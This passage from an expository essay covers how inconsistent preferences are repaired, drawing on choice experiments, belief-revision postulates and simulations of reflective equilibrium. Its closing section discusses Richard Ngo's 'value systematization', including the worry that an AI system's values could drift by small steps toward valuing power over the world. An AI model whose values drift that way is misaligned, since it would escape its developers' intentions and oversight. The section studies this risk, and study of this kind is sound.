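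Reversing either preference would have made Savage consistent, and both changes were equally small, so minimal change didn't determine which to make. He decided by asking what he would want if he knew that one of the first eleven tickets would be drawn. He preferred a certain $500,000 to ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he reversed his preference for gamble 4 and wrote that he had corrected an error. Someone who preferred to take the risk on those eleven tickets would have reversed the other preference.

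Broome has criticised arguments that assume people can become rational by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue that Savage's reasoning withstands this criticism, but that it doesn't support economists' claims to identify the latent preferences behind inconsistent choices. If they are right, Savage's correction doesn't show that he had preferred gamble 3 all along.

### Presenting the argument for a principle

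For *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) discussed people's violations of the postulates with them and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But an experimenter who discusses violations with people can influence their answers.

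In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Each then read an argument for choosing the other way and chose again. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common pattern. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real money in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and the violations again persisted after people read the argument. Most people in these experiments evidently didn't find Savage's reason for correcting himself decisive.

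### Giving up the choice or the principle

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 subjects, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which principles they wanted to follow. The subjects saw six principles as diagrams of coloured circles. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves. They also saw the opposite of each principle. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. About 85 per cent accepted each principle, and about 10 per cent accepted each opposite.

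Subjects then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the principles. Those who had accepted a principle broke it no less often than those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject every conflict between an accepted rule and the subject's choices. The subject could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. This is what they did, in percentages of conflicts:

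| Accepted rule | Conflicts | Did nothing | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six principles | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Transitivity alone | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| The six opposites | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Opposite of transitivity alone | 22 | 23 | 50 | 0 | 27 |

Dropping the rule changes no preference between lotteries, so it is the smaller edit if only comparisons count. This repair isn't available in models like Hansson's, which hold the standard of consistency fixed and adjust the preferences to meet it. Most subjects who resolved a conflict between their choices and a genuine principle also kept the principle and changed the choices, although nobody had told them to.

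These revisions are easy to read too much into, because some people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted, even an absurd one, as the 20 per cent in the third row shows. Revision also depends on effort. Subjects did nothing in 31 per cent of their first opportunities and 40 per cent of their last, a difference that could be chance. When a version of the experiment charged them a dollar for choosing without the rule, that share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

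Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data, allowing for the fact that each person had answered many questions. People changed their choices to fit a genuine principle more often than to fit its opposite, but only two of the six principles produced this result reliably. One was transitivity. The other was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that someone who picks a lottery from a set of three also picks it from a pair drawn from that set. (Arrow's condition has the same name but is different.)

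Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these principles online with 451 Americans. On average, people who had accepted the principle and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite principle. In the original laboratory, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Half of the online participants also accepted the opposite principle, so many may not have understood what they were accepting.

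### Cycles that people keep

The evidence on transitivity comes from only 41 conflicts, and some of these were probably slips. As Bayle and colleagues point out, one lottery was clearly better than the others in two of the three problems that tested transitivity. A cycle in those two problems suggests inattention, whereas the coffee drinker has a reason for each of her three preferences.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries that give people a reason to form a cycle. One set of three pays as follows:

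| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might choose B over A, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose C over B, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and A over C, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Each choice avoids one possible regret but risks another, and the three choices form a cycle.

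Herweg and colleagues tested four principles, including transitivity, on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the absurd opposites, which could make the genuine principles look better by contrast. They called each principle a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and when people reconsidered, they saw all their choices relevant to a principle, whether or not these conflicted with it. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the principle, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it.

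About 70 per cent of the classifiable violations were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73 per cent. It was 83 per cent among another 112 people who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which doesn't show what one lottery would have paid when the other paid badly. Regret over a particular outcome therefore can't fully explain the intentional violations.

The two experiments disagree largely because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had accepted a principle before breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the share of transitivity violations classed as intentional fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Neither figure cleanly measures how many people reject the principle. People accepted a principle by letting it choose for them, so someone who agreed with transitivity but wanted to make her own choices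 would appear to reject it. If she then left a cycle alone because she was tired, she would count as breaking the principle on purpose. Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about tiredness by noting that people changed their minds about the principle in 29 per cent of intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of mistakes. But in the other 71 per cent of intentional cases, their view stayed the same.

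A person who keeps the regret cycle could defend herself as Maurice did. For her, getting €9 when she could have had €24 is a worse outcome than getting €9 when she could have had €5. If the outcomes are described that way, her preferences contain no cycle, and the smallest repair is to change nothing. The experiments record whether people keep such choices, but they can't settle whether it is rational to care about what one could have had.

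### How many choices people change

The rates of revision don't show whether people make the smallest edit. In a three-option cycle like the coffee drinker's, three of the six strict rankings reverse one choice and the other three reverse two. Nielsen and Rehbeck count both as changed choices, and a subject who picked one of the six rankings at random would make the smallest edit half the time.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in several formats, such as a two-stage gamble and the equivalent one-stage gamble. The experimenters then showed them pairs of their answers side by side, asked whether it made sense to choose differently, and let them change one answer, both or neither. About half of the pairs were already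 consistent, which let the experimenters measure how often students changed an answer merely because they were asked about it.

The clearest results come from the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. They revised their answers in 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. By the end, the share of possible inconsistencies between formats had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent, and the share of possible cycles from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Students still chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed events that could have happened but hadn't, perhaps because, like Maurice, they cared about what might have been.

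When two answers conflict because of their format, a student can make them consistent only by reversing exactly one of them, and either will do. Any student who became consistent therefore made the smallest possible change, whether or not she was trying to.

Cycles are a better test because students could make larger changes than necessary. The computer repeatedly set aside any investment that a student had chosen over all the others, or rejected in favour of all the others, until only those in the cycle remained. It then invited the student to rank these or decline. This left every comparison outside the cycle unchanged, as a smallest repair would. Inside the cycle, however, students made a new ranking instead of deciding which old choice to give up. The fall in cycles shows that most students were willing to rank the investments, but it doesn't show whether they changed as few choices as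 possible.

How experimenters present conflicts can also hide the smallest repair. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's test of irrelevant alternatives, the same two lotteries appeared once as a pair and in four different sets of three. Suppose a subject picked the first lottery from all four sets but the second from the pair. Changing the answer to the pair would resolve all four conflicts, while keeping it would require changing the other four answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the conflicts one at a time, so a subject could change all four answers from the sets without noticing that one change was enough. Bayle and colleagues avoided such overlaps by using different lotteries in each test. That makes it easier to tell what a subject regards as a mistake, but it removes the cases in which one change can resolve several conflicts.

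People may give up the choices they hold least firmly. One participant in an online follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all. An agent who ranked her own comparisons by how firmly she holds them would do the same, but this is only one person's remark. An experimenter could test the idea by asking people, before pointing out the conflict, how much they would pay to keep each choice.

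Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation and without errors. The low rate of revision in consistent pairs gives this some support, since it shows that students weren't changing answers at random. But Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that pointing out an inconsistency may itself suggest that it is a fault. Even if every student had accepted transitivity freely, their agreement would show only that they wanted to be consistent, not that reason requires consistency or that the choice they gave up was the mistaken one.

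### Coherence shifts

Reconsidering a choice can also change the values behind it. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), the psychologists Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people to choose between two job offers that differed in several ways, such as salary and commute. Participants rated these attributes separately at first, and again while deciding. Even before committing to an offer, they had shifted their ratings towards the one they would choose. They saw its good points as better than before and the other offer's good points as less important. Psychologists call this a **coherence shift**.

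Choosing between conflicting desires isn't minimal change. Someone who wants both a high salary and a short commute has no inconsistency to repair when one job offers the salary and the other the commute. She only has to prefer one job to the other, and can keep her views on salaries and commutes.

Counting reversed comparisons may miss the shift, because she still prefers more money to less and a short commute to a long one. But the shift can reverse her preferences between other jobs. Suppose the extra salary was worth 6 to her and the short commute 5, so she leaned towards the better-paid job. As she decides, these values become 8 and 2. She then hears of a third job, with the long commute and half of the extra salary. Before the shift, she would have preferred the job with the short commute to this one, by 5 to 3, but now she prefers the third job, by 4 to 2.

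Simon and his colleagues explain such shifts as constraint satisfaction, in which many judgements adjust to one another until they fit together. Harman and his colleagues thought a reasoner should balance this coherence against the amount of change. In these decisions, people gave up some of their earlier valuations to gain coherence, even though nothing required it.

Coherence shifts also weaken the evidence from endorsement. If the diner chose at random between two equally small repairs, she might soon find that Afghan food seemed a little worse than she remembered, or Bangladeshi food a little better. She would then sincerely endorse her new ranking, but she might have endorsed the other ranking just as sincerely if she had chosen the other repair.

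## Whether repeated repairs converge

A **fixed point** of a rule is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Under minimal change, every consistent state is a fixed point. The vacuity postulate, which Alechina and colleagues adopt, likewise ensures that contraction changes nothing when there is nothing to give up. Consolidation leaves a consistent set of preferences unchanged because the set is at distance zero from itself. An agent who moves to the nearest consistent state therefore gets there in one step and stays.

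An agent who repairs one cycle at a time may never reach consistent preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker adds a fourth cup, cocoa (D), to her original three. She prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D and D to B, and her preference between A and B is the weakest of the five. Whenever she notices a cycle, she reverses the weakest preference in it. She first notices the cycle among A, B and C, so she switches to preferring B to A. But she also prefers A to D and D to B, so she now has a new cycle, and its weakest preference is again the one between A and B. When she reverses that preference, the first cycle returns.

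An agent who repairs cycles by dropping preferences instead of reversing them must eventually stop, because she has only finitely many to drop. But she may drop more than necessary. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D, and D to B. If she first drops her preference for A over B, the cycle A, D, B, C remains, and she must drop another preference to break it. Dropping her preference for B over C would have broken both cycles.

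Repair doesn't make preferences simpler either. The lunch regular's 23 dishes have about 2.6 × 10²² strict rankings, all consistent, but almost none follows a short rule such as "the spicier the better". A repair can even make preferences harder to summarise. The house buyer's ranking followed from three criteria until she reversed one comparison, after which no ordering of those criteria produced it.

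Three kinds of event can start the process again:

- **A new option** can complete a cycle. A diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi may find, when a Danish restaurant opens, that she prefers Bangladeshi to Danish and Danish to Afghan.
- **A new input** can conflict with the preferences she has.
- **A redescription** can bring back an old cycle. If Maurice stops minding whether he looks like a coward, his two kinds of evening at home become one option again.

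Each event leads to one more repair and another fixed point. The result of a series of repairs depends partly on the order in which the agent makes them.

### The order in which comparisons come up

Suppose the coffee drinker considers her three comparisons one at a time and keeps each one that is consistent with those she has already kept. Any two are consistent with each other, but by transitivity they imply the reverse of the third. She therefore always rejects the comparison she considers last.

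| Taken up last | Final ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

All three rankings are smallest repairs of her cycle, so here the order only decides which of them she ends up with. The order can also affect the size of the repair. When the café served the third cup in ten colours, A over B belonged to all ten cycles. She loses only that comparison if she takes it up last, but at least ten others if she takes it up first.

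In 2004 the philosopher Christian List worked out when the order in which someone makes connected judgements, of any kind, affects the result. In the same year he and Natalie Gold used this to explain framing effects. In their model, a person has an initial disposition on each question. When a question comes up, she follows her earlier answers if they settle it, and otherwise her disposition. The order of the questions can reverse her answer to one of them exactly when her dispositions include two sets, each consistent on its own, that imply opposite answers to it. The coffee drinker has two such sets, one containing A over B and B over C, and the other containing only C over A.

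The order of consideration makes no difference if a person's dispositions are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. Someone with a cycle can't meet this condition, since anyone who meets it has nothing to repair. Even someone without a cycle can fail it. Suppose the coffee drinker has dropped C over A and left a gap. If she considers A and C first, she has no view about them. If she considers them last, her preferences for A over B and B over C commit her to A over C. Her preferences are coherently extendable, yet the order determines whether she ends up with a gap.

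Gold and List suggest that different descriptions of the same problem lead people to consider the relevant questions in different orders. List points out that whoever sets the order can then steer the outcome. For example, a café that wants the coffee drinker to like three lumps best only has to leave the comparison between two lumps and three until last.

### Small steps and large changes

Giving up preferences one at a time, with the smallest change at each step, can remove more preferences than giving them up together. In an example adapted from Alechina and colleagues, Alice prefers apples to pears and pears to oranges, and therefore apples to oranges. She gives up apple over orange. To keep it from following from the other two preferences, she must also drop one of them, and their algorithm drops pear over orange. Then she gives up apple over pear and has no preferences left. If she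 had given up apple over orange and apple over pear together, she could have kept pear over orange.

Each contraction was as small as possible when she made it. In the first, she had to choose between two equally small edits, and she could not tell which was better until the second. Alechina and colleagues conclude that the agent has to look ahead and that the number of choices she may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of preferences she is giving up.

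Small steps can also add up to a complete reversal, so limiting the size of each repair does not limit the total change. Suppose someone ranks five options and then repeatedly changes her mind about two adjacent ones. Each time, the nearest ranking that fits her new preference reverses only that comparison. After ten such swaps, one for each pair of options, her whole ranking is reversed. The lunch regular could reverse his whole menu in 253 swaps.

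The ten swaps may be harmless, because each one records a real change of mind. The diner's case is more troubling. She starts with the ranking Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese, comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, and settles on Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. Then she goes back to preferring Afghan to Chinese. The nearest ranking that fits is now Afghan, Chinese, Bangladeshi, which reverses only one comparison. This leaves her preferring Chinese to Bangladeshi, although she never had a reason to change her original preference between them. If she keeps changing her mind about Afghan and Chinese, she will alternate between the last two rankings and never return to the first.

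She could prevent this by remembering her original ranking and every input since, and working out the smallest repair from the beginning each time. The order of the inputs then makes no difference, as long as they are compatible. When two of them conflict, she has to decide which one to keep, and if she always keeps the later one, the order matters again.

### Revising a second time

The AGM postulates say a lot about one revision and very little about the next. An agent who satisfies them may rearrange her entrenchment ranking in any way she likes after each change, and therefore give up quite different beliefs the next time. In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for an agent who learns one thing and then another:

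1. If the second piece of information implies the first, the result is the same as if she had learned only the second.
2. If the second contradicts the first, the result is again the same as if she had learned only the second.
3. If she would have accepted the first on learning only the second, she still accepts it after learning both in turn.
4. If she would not have rejected the first on learning only the second, she doesn't reject it after learning both in turn.

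The diner violates the second postulate. Her new preference for Afghan over Chinese contradicts the one she adopted earlier, so the postulate requires her to end up with the ranking that the new preference alone would have produced, which is her original ranking. This requirement resembles the AGM postulate of recovery, and Grüne-Yanoff's objection to recovery also applies to it, because she may have gone back to Afghan food for a new reason.

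Following the second postulate also discards too much when an input has several parts. Suppose the diner acquires two preferences as one input, Chinese over Afghan and Danish over Bangladeshi. Later she goes back to preferring Afghan to Chinese. This contradicts the earlier input as a whole, so the postulate requires her to revise as if she had never acquired either preference.

To follow the postulates, an agent has to remember more than her current preferences. In the preference version, she needs an ordering of all possible rankings, from the one she holds to the one she is furthest from holding. The postulates limit how each input changes this ordering. Rankings that fit the input keep their order among themselves, as do rankings that don't, and no ranking that fits may fall relative to one that doesn't.

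This would also solve the problem that Haret and Wallner found with rules that return several rankings, whose output can't always serve as the next input. The mismatch is just as bad in their earlier version, which takes a strict ranking and may return one with gaps. An agent who stores the whole ordering of rankings can always revise again, but for 23 dishes that ordering would cover 2.6 × 10²² rankings.

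A less demanding method is to keep only the closest rankings and measure the next change from whichever of them is nearer. With this method, the order of the inputs matters even when they don't conflict. Suppose the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan and keeps both of the closest rankings. If a good meal then confirms her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, she settles on Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, the only ranking that fits. If the good meal comes first, it changes nothing, because she already had that preference. When she later comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, she keeps both closest rankings and has no view on Afghan versus Bangladeshi.

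### Upgrades that settle and upgrades that cycle

Two well-known rules satisfy all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The radical upgrade puts everything that fits the input above everything that doesn't. The conservative upgrade changes the ordering as little as possible, moving only the best of the things that fit to the top and leaving the rest in place.

Both rules can also apply directly to an agent's ranking of options. Suppose the house buyer is considering three houses. X is well built, Y is in a good neighbourhood, and Z is both but over her budget, so she ranks them X, Y, Z. One friend keeps telling her to go for quality and another to go for the neighbourhood.

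| Advice | Conservative upgrade | Radical upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| quality | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y |
| neighbourhood | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| quality | X, Y, Z | Z, X, Y |
| neighbourhood | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |

Conservative upgrades make the smaller change at each step, but with them her favourite alternates between X and Y for as long as the advice continues. She never considers Z, the only house that satisfies both friends. With radical upgrades, she settles on Z after two pieces of advice, although X and Y keep swapping places below it.

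In 2009, the logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets proved that an agent's beliefs about ordinary facts eventually stop changing if every input is true, she responds with radical upgrades, and she considers only finitely many possible states of the world. With conservative upgrades, her beliefs may never stop changing.

The actual state fits every true input, so a radical upgrade never lifts a less plausible state above it, and any state that doesn't fit the input falls below it. The group of states at least as plausible as the actual one can therefore only shrink, and at some point it stops shrinking. From then on, every state in the group fits every input, so upgrades no longer change their order, and the most plausible states stay the same.

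Z has every property the friends recommend, so it takes the place of an actual state, which preferences lack. If Z is sold, the buyer's favourite alternates between X and Y under either rule. Repeated advice therefore settles her first choice only if some option satisfies all the advice.

Baltag and Smets also found that repeating the same input can keep an agent changing forever if the input is about her own beliefs. Something similar can happen with preferences. Suppose someone ranks three coats in the order A, B, C and keeps applying the rule "anything but your current favourite" as a radical upgrade. The rule puts B and C above A, then C and A above B, then A and B above C, which restores her original ranking. Each ranking is consistent, so none of them triggers a repair.

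### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have long described a process called **reflective equilibrium**, in which a person starts with judgements she accepts, looks for principles that account for them, gives up some judgements that don't fit, and goes back and forth until judgements and principles agree. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this process into a model that a computer can run.

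The agent in the model has a set of commitments, which are sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. She gives each combination of commitments and theory a score made up of three parts, with these weights in the main examples:

- **Account** (0.35): how closely the implications of the theory match her commitments.
- **Systematicity** (0.55): how few principles the theory needs for the number of sentences it implies.
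- **Faithfulness** (0.1): how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

She first chooses the theory that scores best with her commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on until neither changes. She makes a change only if it raises the score, so she can never return to an earlier state. Since there are finitely many states, the process always ends. The coffee drinker's repairs did not have to raise such a score, so they could keep reversing A over B.

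Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and the negation of the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and the negation of the fourth. They tried four sets of initial commitments, three of them consistent. Three of the four runs ended in the same state, with the first sentence as the only principle. The fourth set fit equally well with the first and the second sentence, and a random choice decided which of two end states the run reached.

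They also ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95 per cent of these runs, the agent ended with the highest score possible from her starting point. When they kept the four original starting points and varied the weights at random, the figure was 88 per cent. The other runs got stuck at a state where changing only the theory or only the commitments brought no improvement.

One of the four examples shows where the agreement comes from. The agent starts with the third, fourth, fifth and seventh sentences and the negation of the sixth. These are consistent, so minimal repair would leave them alone. Once she adopts the first sentence as her principle, it accounts for everything except the seventh. She then has three choices, and the scoring rule puts a price on each:

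| What she does about the seventh sentence | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| keeps it without explaining it | 0.35 × 1/49 |
| adds it to the theory as a second principle | 0.55 × 1/49 |
| gives it up | 0.10 × 1/49 |

Each part of the score is 1 − x², and in each row one part has x = 1/7. She gives up the seventh sentence, although it conflicts with nothing she believes, because faithfulness has the lowest weight. If faithfulness had the highest weight, she would keep it. Beisbart and colleagues say that how conservative the method is depends on the weights, and they leave open who should set them. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tests the model against three variants and concludes that the choice between them depends on what the model is used for.

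In another example, the agent uses simplicity to break a tie that she can't break by minimal change alone. She accepts the second, third, fourth and fifth sentences, and the second contradicts the fourth. Dropping either would make her consistent, but she drops the second because a single principle accounts for the other three.

Agreement between people is harder to reach. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found that the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

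A forum comment from 2013, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that one person's moral judgements might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers the arguments. They might also have none, if her conclusions keep changing as she reconsiders the same arguments. The model of Beisbart and colleagues excludes the second possibility by assuming that the agent measures every change by the same score. In the experiments on job offers, people's valuations changed while they were deciding. If the weights in the score change in the same way, a person can raise her score at every step and still return to judgements she had already revised.

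### Values that become systematic

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects values to become simpler over time. In *Value systematization*, he describes how an agent learns to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides others. Ngo is mostly concerned with artificial agents, and worries that an AI system that values curiosity and access to tools, for example, might come to value power over the world instead.

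Systematisation, as Ngo describes it, balances simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. An agent that only repairs inconsistencies is conservative but doesn't favour simplicity. So his prediction doesn't contradict the claim that repair stops at the first consistent state, but it adds a pressure towards simplicity, and the source of that pressure needs explaining.

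Ngo points to the way neural networks learn as a source of simplicity. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps networks generalise. A system might also learn to prefer intentions it can describe and justify quickly, if training rewards that. These pressures would push a system's values towards simplicity whether or not those values were consistent, but they don't justify simplicity.

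Ngo comes closer to giving a reason when he observes that unsystematic values often don't apply to a new case, or leave it unclear what to do. His example is a deontologist who follows several moral rules and has no procedure for cases in which two of them clash. But this is an argument for filling gaps, and an agent can fill each gap by a separate judgement. The extension theorems guarantee that a finite set of coherently extendable preferences has a completion, but not that the completion is simple.

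The argument is stronger if new options keep arriving. The lunch regular who judges dishes one by one has to taste and place every new dish, but someone who ranks dishes by spiciness already knows where it belongs. An agent that meets thousands of new cases a day has good reason to adopt a short rule, even one that overturns some of its earlier judgements. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that judging new cases takes effort, and no theory of minimal repair makes that assumption.

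Ngo doubts that the pressure is always strong. He notes that people rarely feel the urge to systematise their taste in food, and that AI systems may systematise less than humans do, because human brains are far more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. He also describes an opposite process, **value concretization**, in which a broad value narrows. A system that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money, if money is the only resource it encounters in training. The two processes can work together. Once an agent has brought all but one of its values under a single broad value, the remaining one looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it makes the whole set much simpler. The agent in the simulation gave up the seventh sentence in much the same way.

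Conservatism limits how far repeated repairs can change an agent's values, but its effectiveness depends on what the agent compares itself with. Ngo doubts that AI systems will end up with values as alien as maximising some tiny molecular pattern, partly because their earlier versions would find such a goal undesirable and hesitate to change so much. This argument holds if the earlier version can see where the changes lead, or if the agent keeps comparing itself with its starting point, as the agent in the simulation does. If it compares each new set of values only with the previous one, it can reach such a goal by small steps, just as ten swaps of adjacent options can reverse a ranking of five.
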